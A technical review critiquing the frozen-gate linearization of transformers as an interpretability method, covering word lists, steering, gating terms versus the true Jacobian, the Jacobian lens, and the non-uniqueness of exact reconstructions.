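The counts are lower than the conclusions suggest. Golden takes the first pattern as support for the hypothesis that the dominant direction in transformers provides a grammatical framework for the sentence, but the pattern covers only 21 phrases. Golden also writes that non-English words appear in "nearly every example" from Qwen, but the count of clear cases is 38. Golden gives no rule for sorting the phrases, and some assignments are debatable. "Could drive" is classed as abstract for Llama and concrete for Qwen because Llama's words include "distracted" and "uninsured", and Qwen's include "drunk" and "uphill".

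Much the same fragments appear for unrelated prompts. "While walking" and "The deep water" both give "e", "eer" and "ection". "To begin" shares "e" and "eed" with "While walking", and "e" and "eel" with "The deep water". The bridge prompt also gives "e" and "eer", in a late layer's map for the final "the". Golden interprets the fragments as a sign that Qwen builds words from parts, but fragments that recur across unrelated phrases probably belong to a direction that is present whatever the prompt is. Golden could have checked this by shuffling the prompts and testing whether people can match the word lists to the right phrases better than chance.

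The Chinese words are clearly related to their phrases. Golden calls this multilingual reasoning, which is a stronger claim than the lists support. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* raises a doubt about similar results from the Jacobian lens, and the same doubt applies here. Words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar vectors, so a direction that favors "fragrance" would also favor its Chinese equivalents. A model could produce such a list without using Chinese in any step toward its English answer.

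Most of the differences between the models lie in the second and third vectors. These vectors matter only if the pieces they belong to affect the output. Qwen's average stable rank for the first token is 1.01, and at that rank the second singular value is at most a tenth of the first. Qwen's later tokens have higher stable ranks, so their second pieces may well be larger. Removing one of these pieces would show whether the words in it affect the model's prediction.

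### Steering with a map from another prompt

Researchers often steer a language model by adding a fixed vector to one of its middle layers. Golden used a frozen map instead. Let $A_L(x_{\text{steer}})$ be the map from the embeddings to layer $L$, computed on the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge". Golden multiplies this map by the embeddings of a new prompt and mixes the result into the new prompt's own vector at that layer, $h_L(x_{\text{new}})$:

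$$h = \lambda\, h_L(x_{\text{new}}) + (1-\lambda)\, A_L(x_{\text{steer}})\, x_{\text{new}}.$$

The remaining layers then run as usual. The number $\lambda$ sets the mixture, and the paper doesn't give the values used. It presents one example for each of three models, and Golden calls these examples pilot results.

| Model and layer | New prompt | Usual continuation | Steered continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
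| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | "I'm going to arizona to see the" | The Grand Canyon | The Grand Canyon, with a hike on the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" |
| Qwen 3 8B, layer 24 | "Here is a painting of the" | A scene with two people beside a building | The Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 33 | "I went to new york to see the" | The memorial and museum | A Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge" |

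The steering clearly changed what the models wrote. Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture actual semantic representations, but their low rank suggests a simpler explanation. If each token's matrix has one dominant piece, then

$$A_L(x_{\text{steer}})\,x_{\text{new}} \approx \sum_i s_i\,(v_i\cdot x_{\text{new},i})\,u_i .$$

The new prompt affects this sum only through the numbers $v_i \cdot x_{\text{new},i}$, and the directions $u_i$ all come from "The Golden Gate". If one token's piece dominates the sum, the map adds the same direction to the layer for every prompt, so it is an ordinary steering vector whose strength varies with the prompt.

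The matrix that sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(3x_2,\ 0.1x_1)$ is an example. It maps (0.5, 2) to (6, 0.05) and (1, 0.4) to (1.2, 0.1). These outputs differ in length by a factor of five and in direction by about four degrees. The amount can also be negative. The input (1, −1) gives (−3, 0.1), which would push the model away from the concept.

If Llama's prompts all begin with the beginning-of-text marker, the first token's matrix multiplies the same embedding each time, so it gives any new prompt exactly the vector it contributed to "The Golden Gate". This doesn't require the matrix to have a low rank.

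It is uncertain how well the approximation fits at layer 24 or 33. In Llama 3.2 3B the stable rank falls with depth, so a middle layer's map has a higher stable rank than the map to the output. Golden gives no figures for the maps used in steering. The formula also doesn't specify how the matrices of a three-word phrase pair up with the tokens of a longer prompt.

A map that is exact for one prompt may not be exact for another. Steering combines the frozen gates from "The Golden Gate" with another prompt's words, which produces a vector that the model would not compute for either prompt.

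An easy control would be to mix in the model's own vector for "The Golden Gate" at layer $L$. Computing this vector requires one run of the model and no matrices, and the exact reconstruction guarantees that it equals $A_L(x_{\text{steer}})\,x_{\text{steer}}$. If the vector steers the models equally well, the matrices add nothing to an established technique. Golden doesn't report this comparison, or how often steering failed on other prompts.

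### Golden's case for the method

Golden's main practical argument for the method is that it needs no training. Sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative, are extra networks that learn to break a model's internal vectors into many separate features. Researchers must train a new one for each model and layer, which took substantial computing power for Gemma 2 9B. The frozen map works immediately on any open model with gated activations and no biases, and someone with a suitable GPU can get a word list for a prompt within a minute.

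Golden acknowledges that the analysis covers a limited range of examples and proposes computing the maps for many predictions across a large dataset. The first version of the paper also suggests searching the leading singular vectors for bias, misinformation or toxic content. The missing tests would matter a great deal for such a search, because it could miss a harmful association in a vector with a small singular value, and a word read from the leading vectors might have no effect on what the model writes.

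*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes methods that find which concepts a model's vectors contain from methods that find how the model computes them, and places the Jacobian lens in the first group. In a comment on the review, Golden replied that for a particular input the frozen map captures exactly how the model computes a representation. This is true in the sense that the map is a product that includes every multiplication, but the word lists describe only the product's inputs and outputs. In practice, readers have learned more from the lists about concepts than about computation.

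No independent replication or detailed critique of these readings appears to have been published by December 2026. Another comment on the same review gives an example of a stricter test. The commenter used a published Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint, and set the success criterion beforehand. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a baseline that used only word frequencies, too small a margin to meet the criterion. On control inputs with nothing to detect, the lens stayed near chance. Golden's word lists could be tested in a similar way, with random weights and the logit lens as additional baselines.

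## How the frozen map differs from the true derivative

Freezing a transformer's gates at one input gives a matrix that reproduces the output at that input. The ordinary Jacobian gives the rate at which the output changes with the input, and it differs from the frozen matrix because it includes how the gates change. Corresponding entries of the two matrices can even have opposite signs, so the frozen matrix does not reliably show whether raising an input raises or lowers the output.

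### The gating terms

When $y = A(x)\,x$, each output entry is a sum of products, $y_r = \sum_k A_{rk}(x)\,x_k$. The product rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial y_r}{\partial x_c} = A_{rc}(x) + \sum_k \frac{\partial A_{rk}(x)}{\partial x_c}\,x_k .$$

The left side is an entry of the ordinary Jacobian $J(x)$, and the first term on the right is the same entry of the frozen map. The remaining sum contains the gating terms. Writing $G(x)$ for the matrix of these sums,

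$$J(x) = A(x) + G(x).$$

For a function of one number, $f(z) = g(z)\,z$, this becomes $f'(z) = g(z) + g'(z)\,z$. The tangent slope $f'(z)$ is the secant slope $g(z)$ plus a gating term $g'(z)\,z$. A ReLU's gate is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, so on each side of zero its gating term is zero and the two slopes agree.

The gating terms also make the frozen map of a transformer exact only at its own input, and they determine how quickly its error grows away from that input. If the input changes by a small amount $\delta$, the output changes by about $J(x)\,\delta$, but the frozen map gives $A(x)\,\delta$. The error is about $G(x)\,\delta$, which is usually of the same order as the change in output.

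### The response to scaling

Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input answers a different question from the one a reconstruction asks. By the chain rule,

$$J(x)\,x = \frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\alpha x)\Big|_{\alpha=1},$$

which is the rate at which the output changes as the whole input is scaled up. It equals the output when the function is homogeneous of degree one, and generally not otherwise. Golden explains the ordinary Jacobian's failure to rebuild a transformer's output by saying that the transformer isn't linear. But a ReLU network isn't linear either, and its Jacobian works. The difference lies in how the two respond to scaling.

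RMSNorm is the extreme case, because doubling its input leaves the output unchanged. At (3, 4), without learned constants, its ordinary Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.181 & -0.136 \\ -0.136 & 0.102 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The frozen map, 0.283 times the identity, gives the correct output of (0.85, 1.13).

A transformer ends with a normalization of this kind. Suppose that the last token's embedding contributes (3, 0) to the final residual stream and a single attention layer adds (0, 4). The attention layer reads a normalized copy of the embeddings, so scaling them up increases the (3, 0) but leaves the (0, 4) unchanged. $J(x)\,x$ is then the matrix above times (3, 0), or (0.54, −0.41), while the output is still (0.85, 1.13). In a transformer, $J(x)\,x$ describes how the output shifts when the embeddings are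 scaled up relative to what the layers add.

The vectors (0.54, −0.41) and (0.85, 1.13) are perpendicular because, without learned constants, the final normalization gives every output the same length. A small change to the input can then change the output's direction but not its length, so every column of the ordinary Jacobian is perpendicular to $y$. Multiplying the Jacobian by a vector therefore cannot produce $y$, and the relative error of $J(x)\,x$ as a reconstruction is at least 1. Learned constants change the angles, but the Jacobian still cannot produce $y$ if we ignore the tiny $\epsilon$ in the denominator. This explains the mismatch Golden found when multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings.

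### When the two disagree about the sign

At $z = -2$, Swish has a frozen gate of 0.119 and a gating term of −0.210, so its true slope is −0.091. If $z$ rises from −2 to −1.9, the output falls from −0.238 to −0.247, but the frozen gate predicts a rise to −0.226. The same reversal happens at every input below Swish's minimum at about −1.28, because the curve slopes downward there but the gate is always positive.

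In the attention example, the tokens were 1 and 2, the second was the query, and the output was 1.881. Raising the first token from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output to 1.872, although the token's frozen coefficient is positive. The first token now matches the query better, so it takes attention from the second token, whose value is larger, and this lowers the output more than the increase in the first token's value raises it. Deleting the first token would leave all the attention on the second and raise the output from 1.881 to 2, while subtracting the first token's frozen contribution would lower it from 1.881 to 1.762.

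| Operation and input | Frozen coefficient | Gating terms | True derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish at −2 | 0.119 | −0.210 | −0.091 |
| RMSNorm at (3, 4), first entry to first output | 0.283 | −0.102 | 0.181 |
| RMSNorm at (3, 4), first entry to second output | 0 | −0.136 | −0.136 |
| Attention, first token | 0.119 | −0.210 | −0.091 |
| Attention, second token | 0.881 | 0.315 | 1.196 |

(The first token's numbers match those for Swish because the attention output is 2 plus half of Swish at $2x_1 - 4$, with the second token held at 2.)

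Gated MLPs add another kind of disagreement. Take the hidden unit that receives 2 from $W_{\text{gate}}h$ and 3 from $W_{\text{up}}h$, and let $w_g$ and $w_u$ be the corresponding rows of the two matrices. The true gradient of its output is

$$1.76\,w_u + 3.27\,w_g ,$$

and freezing the Swish factor keeps only the first term. A change to $h$ along $w_g$ can open or close the unit, but if $w_g$ is perpendicular to $w_u$, the frozen map gives that change no effect at all. The frozen map therefore credits whatever passes through an open gate and gives no credit to whatever opened it.

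The frozen coefficients are still correct as a division of the output. The first token did enter the attention sum as 0.119 times its value, but this does not imply that more of that token would have increased the output.

### Value transport, query gating and key gating

For attention, the gating terms have an exact formula that separates the roles of queries and keys. Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, derive it for one attention head. They start from the derivative of the softmax. If the scores change by $ds_j$, the weight on token $j$ changes by

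$$da_j = a_j\Big(ds_j - \sum_k a_k\,ds_k\Big),$$

so a token gains attention only if its score rises by more than the weighted average. A token can affect the scores in two ways. As the query, it changes the score of every token it attends to. As a key, it changes only its own score.

Let $h_m$ be the vector at position $m$ and $i$ the position of the query. The score of token $j$ is $h_i^\top W_{QK}h_j$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. With the report's other symbols, the derivative of the head's output at position $i$ with respect to $h_m$ is

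$$J_{im} = \underbrace{a_{i,m}W_{OV}}_{\text{value transport}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{1}_{m=i}\,W_{OV}\,\Sigma_i\,W_{QK}^\top}_{\text{query gating}} + \underbrace{a_{i,m}W_{OV}(h_m-\mu_i)(W_{QK}^\top h_i)^\top}_{\text{key gating}} .$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the attention-weighted average of the attended vectors, and $\Sigma_i$ is their covariance with the same weights. The factor $\mathbf{1}_{m=i}$ is 1 if the changed token is also the query and 0 otherwise. The value transport term is the head's frozen map, and freezing removes the other two terms.

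In the two-token example, every weight matrix is 1, the average $\mu$ is 1.881, and the covariance is 0.105. The first token acts only as a value and a key, so the output's derivative with respect to it is 0.119 − 0.210 = −0.091. The second token is also the query, so the derivative with respect to it is 0.881 + 0.105 + 0.210 = 1.196.

The formula shows when freezing attention does little harm. If all the attended vectors are identical, moving attention from one to another changes nothing, and both gating terms vanish. They also vanish when the head puts all its weight on one token. Do and Thai prove that the size of the query term is at most

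$$\tfrac12\,\|W_{OV}\|\,\|W_{QK}\|\,D^2\Big(1-\sum_j a_{i,j}^2\Big),$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two attended vectors. In the two-token example, $D$ is 1 and the last factor is 0.21, so the bound is 0.105, exactly the size of the query term.

The gating terms also act in few directions. The key term is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one. The rank of the query term is at most the number of dimensions spanned by the differences between the attended vectors, which is at most seven for an eight-token prompt. These terms can still matter a great deal, because a low-rank term can be large.

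### Differences that shrink under frozen attention and grow under full attention

Do and Thai used the formula to ask whether freezing attention can change the verdict on a small difference between two vectors. They look for directions $v$ in which

$$\|J_{\text{value}}\,v\| < \|v\| < \|J_{\text{full}}\,v\|.$$

A difference in such a direction shrinks when the attention weights are frozen but grows when they respond. This happens for the second token in the example, where the difference is multiplied by 0.881 with frozen weights and by 1.196 when they respond. Adding only the query term to the frozen map gives 0.986, which still shrinks the difference, but adding only the key term gives 1.091, so the key term alone is enough to cause the reversal.

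Real models have too many directions to test one at a time, so Do and Thai turn the search into an eigenvalue problem. For each direction that shrinks under frozen weights, they divide the squared length that gating adds by the squared length that value transport removes. For the second token, gating adds 0.654 and value transport removes 0.224, a ratio of 2.9. A ratio above 1 means that the difference grows once gating is included. The largest eigenvalue is the largest ratio, and the number of eigenvalues above 1 is the dimension of the largest subspace in which every direction changes from shrinking to growing.

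They applied this to GPT-2 Medium, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B on Wikipedia text. When comparing whole attention layers, they added the residual stream's own contribution to both Jacobians. At one position in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, they found a 47-dimensional subspace in which every difference shrank under frozen attention and grew under full attention. They then made small changes to the vector, reran the attention computation and compared the results with the formula. In every direction tested, the formula correctly predicted whether a reversal occurred and whether the query term, the key term or both were responsible.

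Frozen attention barely shrank the direction with the highest ratio, so a modest gating term was enough to reverse the shrinkage. In another direction, value transport removed much of the difference, but full attention still enlarged it when the query and key terms were both included. Neither term was enough alone. Adding their separate effects would have missed this enlargement, because the squared length also depends on how the terms line up.

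Reversals appeared in all four models and at every depth examined, and most of those sampled came from the query term. But these comparisons used only two prompts per model and random 64-dimensional subspaces, and in the detailed GPT-2 test a blind random search found no reversal within its search limit. The experiments are good evidence that frozen attention can give the wrong answer about growth in real models. They don't show that it usually does, and they cover one attention layer at a time, not the path from the embeddings to the output.

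### Effective rank from the embeddings to the last layer

The ordinary Jacobian can also be used to check the low ranks reported for frozen maps. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed it for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each of 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text, they differentiated every layer at the last token's vector just before that layer. Multiplying the layers' Jacobians shows how a small change at the start would affect the final residual stream.

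They summarize the singular values $s_k$ of this product by its effective rank:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{s_k^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

If $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $m$. It differs from the stable rank that Golden uses, which divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square. The effective rank gives more weight to a long tail of small values and is never lower than the stable rank. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of 2 and an effective rank of 20.

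In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together, out of 4,096 dimensions. Gemma's full product had an effective rank of 5.9. Fernando and Guitchounts also tested OLMo at its random initialization, where the full product had an effective rank of about 326. By the end of pretraining, this had fallen to about 42. They call this a fall of two orders of magnitude, but it is about eightfold. Their calculation also kept only 512 singular values at each step, so the measured rank of the untrained model could not have exceeded 512.

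The untrained model is the most useful part of the experiment because it provides a baseline. In any network, multiplying many matrices together concentrates the result in fewer directions, and comparing the trained and untrained models shows how much training adds to this effect. Golden's rank figures have no such baseline.

A second experiment links the narrowing to the learned structure of the matrices. Fernando and Guitchounts split each layer's average Jacobian into a part fixed by its eigenvalues and a remainder that feeds some directions into others. Deleting the remainder raised the effective rank of the full product from 7.1 to 45.4 in Llama and from 55.5 to 314 in trained OLMo. (The starting values differ slightly from the earlier ones.) Replacing the remainder with random numbers of the same total size raised Llama's rank further, to about 216, so the narrowing depends on how the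 learned remainder is arranged.

Fernando and Guitchounts cite Golden's stable ranks of about 1 to 3 for Llama 3.2 3B and consider the agreement strong evidence that the narrowing is a real property of transformers. The agreement is some evidence, since the two groups used different matrices, but it is looser than it sounds because they also used different models and measures of rank. Golden also kept the whole prompt in place when taking derivatives, while Fernando and Guitchounts differentiated each layer with only the last token of each sample present. With only one score in the softmax, the attention weight is always 1 and both attention gating terms are zero. Their Jacobians can therefore differ from frozen ones only through the MLPs and the normalization.

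Equal ranks would not show that the directions match, either. If one piece of the frozen map dominates, its output direction lies close to $y$. Without learned constants, the final normalization makes this the one direction in which the ordinary Jacobian of $y$ has no effect. Fernando and Guitchounts stop just before that normalization, so their ranks don't reflect the difference.

A result about gates in a different architecture suggests how the ranks of the frozen map and the true derivative could differ. In *JPmHC*, Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic (2026) study transformers that mix several parallel residual streams using weights computed from the input. They prove that letting these weights vary adds a low-rank term to the Jacobian, so the spread of most singular values changes little. In their simulations of one type of mixing, though, that term accounted for most of the excess in the average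 squared singular value. A few large singular values can produce such an excess, and these also affect stable rank the most.

Fernando and Guitchounts state that frozen maps cannot describe a model's sensitivity to small changes or its stability, and the derivation of the gating terms supports this. For RMSNorm at (3, 4), the frozen map has two singular values of 0.283, while the ordinary Jacobian has one of 0.283 and one of 0. The frozen map therefore passes on a change along (3, 4) that RMSNorm removes.

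They also point out that singular values don't show rotation, which appears in complex eigenvalues. About 98% of the eigenvalues of their average Jacobians are complex. This limitation comes from the singular value decomposition, not from freezing. A single layer's frozen map is also square, so one could compute its eigenvalues too.

### Anthropic's Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens also starts from ordinary Jacobians, but it gives up exactness for any one prompt in order to find something that holds across many. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

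$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

$J_\ell$ is a Jacobian averaged over 1,000 prompts, the positions $t$ within them, and the current and later positions $t'$ that a change at $t$ could affect. Multiplying a vector $h_\ell$ from the middle of the model by $J_\ell$, then applying the usual normalization and unembedding, gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. The Jacobian is averaged because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes a general tendency to mention a concept with that prompt's particular use of it.

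| | Frozen map | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives through the gates | Left out | Included by default |
| Prompts behind each matrix | One | 1,000 |
| Starting point | Token embeddings, or any later layer | A middle layer |
| Rebuilds the output | Exactly, for its own prompt | No |

In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was worse at predicting the model's next word than the logit lens or the tuned lens, which adds a map trained to predict the output. But it was the best of the three at finding concepts that the model needed for an answer but didn't mention. Removing its directions also changed the model's output about twice as much on questions that take several steps. So among these lenses, accuracy at predicting the output was a poor guide to which one found the concepts the model was using.

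An appendix to the paper tests a partly frozen version of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues block the derivatives through queries and keys, which holds the attention weights fixed, and let the other gates vary. They describe this as separating "what gets moved" from "what gets attended to". The versions of the lens gave fairly similar results in Sonnet 4.5, and freezing attention could even make interventions on the directions more effective.

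Attention's gating terms may still be large on individual prompts and cancel in the average. In the two-token example, the first token's derivative is −0.091 when its value is 1 and 1.091 when its value is 3. The corresponding frozen coefficients are 0.119 and 0.881. The gating terms, −0.210 and 0.210, cancel, so both pairs average exactly 0.5. The terms won't cancel so exactly across real prompts, but they may partly cancel because the key term depends on how a token differs from those around it, which varies with context.

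Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens, which averages Jacobians, responds most to directions that strongly affect the final layer, have a similar effect at later positions, and behave the same way across contexts. If a direction's effects point different ways in different prompts, they largely cancel in the average. They also compared singular values for four open models and found that the average Jacobian can differ greatly from the individual Jacobians it is computed from. So the lens can't be used to check the rank or the singular vectors of a frozen map for one prompt, even when both come from the same layer.

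The frozen map leaves out part of how a model computes its variables, because freezing removes the comparison of queries and keys that sets the attention weights. This qualifies Golden's claim that the lens finds the variables while the frozen map captures how the model computes them.

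## Many different matrices rebuild the same output

Infinitely many matrices reproduce a given output exactly, and some of them contain no information about the network that produced it. So a small reconstruction error is not a reason to trust the particular coefficients in a frozen map. Reasons to trust them have to come from how the map is built or how well its coefficients do in other tests.

### A reconstruction that ignores the network

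For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$ is an exact reconstruction:

$$\frac{y\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\,x = y\,\frac{x^\top x}{\|x\|^2} = y .$$

It has rank one, and computing it takes only the input and the output. If $A$ is an exact matrix and $B$ is any matrix that sends $x$ to zero, then $A+B$ is also exact, because $(A+B)x = Ax + 0 = y$. Conversely, any two exact matrices differ by a matrix that sends $x$ to zero.

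For an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the token matrices placed side by side have 3,072 rows of 24,576 entries. Each row must satisfy one equation, which leaves 24,575 of its entries free.

RMSNorm at (3, 4) is a small example. Its frozen map $A$ is 0.283 times the identity. Its ordinary Jacobian $J$ sends (3, 4) to zero, so $A + cJ$ returns the correct output for every number $c$. Setting $c = -1$ gives

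$$A - J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.102 & 0.136 \\ 0.136 & 0.181 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is exactly the rank-one matrix $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$.

The rank-one matrix is also a useful baseline for the word lists in Golden's paper. For a prompt, it splits into one matrix per token, $yx_i^\top/\|x\|^2$, each with a stable rank of exactly 1. The left singular vector is the output embedding, up to length and sign, so it decodes to the predicted word and the runners-up. The right singular vector is the token's embedding, so it decodes to that token. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the left vectors give "most" and the right vectors give "bridge", "Marin" and "is", similar to what Golden found for the frozen map.

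Golden's maps differ from this matrix in that they have more singular vectors, and their right singular vectors also match words unrelated to the prompt. But this matrix was built without regard to how the network works, and it also has low rank, the predicted word on the left and the prompt's words on the right, so these properties are not evidence about the network's computation.

### Three ways to divide one gated unit

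Restricting the choice to maps that come from freezing parts of the network still leaves several. Take the input $x = (1, 1)$ and one hidden unit of a gated MLP:

$$\text{Swish}(2x_1)\cdot(3x_2) = 1.7616 \times 3 = 5.285 .$$

| Frozen parts | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The Swish factor, as in Golden's rule for Llama | 0 | 5.285 |
| The factor $3x_2$ and the sigmoid inside Swish | 5.285 | 0 |
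| The average of the two maps | 2.642 | 2.642 |

All three rows rebuild the output at (1, 1), but they divide it between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in very different ways. Integrated gradients, with zero as the reference, give a fourth division, with 2.94 for $x_1$ and 2.34 for $x_2$.

Deleting inputs doesn't determine how to divide the output between them, because setting either input to zero reduces the output from 5.285 to zero. The two effects add up to twice the output, so no division into parts that sum to 5.285 can match both.

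The same choice arises in every gated MLP of a language model, and Llama 3.2 3B has 28. Even if we use the same rule for every unit in a layer and allow only the first two rules, each prompt has $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) exact maps.

### Arguments for freezing the gate

The usual argument for the first rule comes from LSTMs, recurrent networks whose memory cells multiply a signal by a gate between 0 and 1. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) points out that the gates were designed to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. It therefore gives all the credit for a product to the signal, as freezing the gate does.

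They also give a mathematical argument for crediting the signal rather than the gate. To explain a product, they find the nearest point where it is zero and ask which factor had to change to get there. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so only the signal can bring the product to zero.

This argument doesn't apply to Llama's MLPs. The Swish factor is zero when its input is zero, so either factor can make the product zero. In the example, the Swish factor receives 2 and the other factor is 3, so the nearest zero of the product is where the Swish factor is zero, which would favor crediting $x_1$. Arras and colleagues note that a different choice of functions for the signal and the gate can call for a different rule.

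Their experiments favored freezing the gate in ordinary LSTMs. In one test, they removed up to five words from each of 1,849 movie-review sentences, in order of score. Freezing the gates identified the influential words about as well as deleting words one at a time. Splitting the credit equally, or in proportion to the two inputs, was barely better than random.

In another test, Arras and colleagues trained 50 small LSTMs, each with one memory cell, to add two numbers hidden in a sequence. The credit for each number should rise with the number. With frozen gates, the correlation was above 0.999 for both numbers, while an equal split gave 0.29 for the first and 0.51 for the second. The results for frozen gates got worse with more cells, and they suggest that the gates were then storing some of the numbers too.

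The two factors in attention, the weights and the values, are less alike than the two factors in a gated MLP. The softmax returns equal positive weights even when every score is zero, so its secant slope, like that of softplus, becomes huge near zero. The values don't have this problem. This is a good technical reason to freeze the attention weights and leave the values variable, but it doesn't show that the weights should get no credit.

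### Arguments for splitting the credit

Splitting the credit for a product equally between its two factors seems fair, because neither has any effect without the other. *MambaLRP* (2024) splits credit this way for the multiplicative gates of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The AttnLRP method does the same for the product of attention weights and values, then passes the weights' half back to the queries and keys.

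Arras and colleagues showed in their work on transformers that an equal split needs only a small change to the detaching procedure. The code computes the product twice at half strength and detaches one copy:

$$\tfrac12\, z_a z_b + \text{detach}\!\left(\tfrac12\, z_a z_b\right).$$

The output stays the same, and each factor gets half the credit.

They then compared frozen attention with AttnLRP on about 28,500 sentences for each model family. In each sentence, the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, with a misleading noun between the subject and the verb. A good method should rank the subject as one of the two most important tokens.

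| Model | Frozen attention | AttnLRP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 69% | 78% | 8% |
| BERT large | 56% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | 74% | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 78% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 88% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 89% | 24% |

AttnLRP did much better on Llama and somewhat better on BERT, but frozen attention did better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The same choice also arises in gated MLPs, which only Llama has among the three families, so the large gap there may not be due to attention alone. Their benchmark also assumes that a model relies mainly on the subject, which is likely but not certain.

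A different test gave the opposite ranking for BERT. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores with the effect of leaving out each token. On two sets of movie reviews, the scores with frozen attention agreed better with these effects. Freezing helped most in the middle and late layers, while splitting could work better in the early ones. The researchers acknowledge that AttnLRP does better on the common tests that insert or delete many tokens in order of importance.

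You et al. also found that the credits from an equal split depend on how the computation is bracketed, even though the function and its gradient stay the same. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the inputs get credits of 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4).

Freezing has a similar weakness. If two factors are both plain matrix products, swapping them leaves the function unchanged but changes which one is called the gate, and therefore which inputs the output is attributed to.

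The best rule depends on the model, the layer and the test, although every rule that conserves the total passes the reconstruction check.

### What the gates hide

A frozen map records the values of the gates but not how the network computed them. The following three units all output 5.285 at (1, 1), and freezing the Swish factor gives them the same coefficients.

| Unit | Frozen coefficients | True slope in $x_1$ |
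|---|---|---|
| $\text{Swish}(2x_1)\cdot 3x_2$ | (0, 5.285) | 6.54 |
| $\text{Swish}(2x_2)\cdot 3x_2$ | (0, 5.285) | 0 |
| $\text{Swish}(4x_2-2x_1)\cdot 3x_2$ | (0, 5.285) | −6.54 |

Raising $x_1$ opens the gate in the first unit, leaves it unchanged in the second and closes it in the third. Nobody could use the frozen map to tell these units apart. The other rule for freezing would separate them, but it would not separate units that differ in how they compute the factor $3x_2$.

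In the LSTM work, Arras and colleagues built a task in which this loss matters. An agent moves along a line and has to pick up a moneybag before collecting coins. At the end, it receives a reward only for the coins it collected after the moneybag. They trained an LSTM with a simplified memory cell to predict the reward from the agent's moves, then asked which events had led to the reward.

With the gates frozen, all the credit went to the coins and none to the moneybag, because the moneybag affected the prediction only through a gate. The LSTM had stored the pickup of the moneybag and used it to open the gate of a coin counter. When the researchers let some credit pass through the gates, the moneybag and the moves that led to it received credit too.

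In a language model, a word such as "not" might likewise act mainly through the gates. Its own term in the frozen map could then be small, even though removing the word would reverse the meaning of the sentence.

### How much a network learns in its gates

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, tried to measure how much of a ReLU network's learning goes into its gates. They write the output as a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input, times 1 or 0 depending on whether all its gates are open, times the product of its weights:

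$$f(x) = \sum_{\text{paths } p} x_p \cdot \text{gates}_p(x) \cdot \text{weights}_p .$$

The gates change from one image to the next, but the weights don't.

To separate the two, they used a pair of networks with the same structure. The first only determines which gates are open for a given image. The second uses those gates but has its own weights, which start random and are then trained. They compared gates from an untrained network with gates from a fully trained one, keeping the gate network fixed in both cases.

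The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). SGD and Adam are training algorithms, and the figures are test accuracies.

| Network and data | Random gates | Learned gates | Ordinary ReLU network | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | 95.85% | 97.10% | 97.85% | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% | 85% |
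| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, SGD | 58.92% | 63.06% | 67.02% | 51% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, Adam | 64.86% | 71.40% | 72.43% | 86% |
| Convolutional with pooling, CIFAR-10, SGD | 67.36% | 78.52% | 78.90% | 97% |
| Convolutional with pooling, CIFAR-10, Adam | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% | 95% |

For the last network, accuracy also rose steadily when the gates came from later in training. Gates taken after 10 rounds gave about 72%, and gates taken after 60 rounds did as well as the ordinary network.

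Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates hold almost all the information that a ReLU network learns. This fits the results for networks with pooling, but in one of the other cases the learned gates closed only half of the gap. Random gates also did far better than the 10% expected from guessing. They still vary with the image, and the trained weights can use this variation.

Even so, the experiment seriously challenges the idea that a frozen map captures everything a network does. The network had learned which gates to open for each image, but a frozen map takes the gate values for a single image as given.

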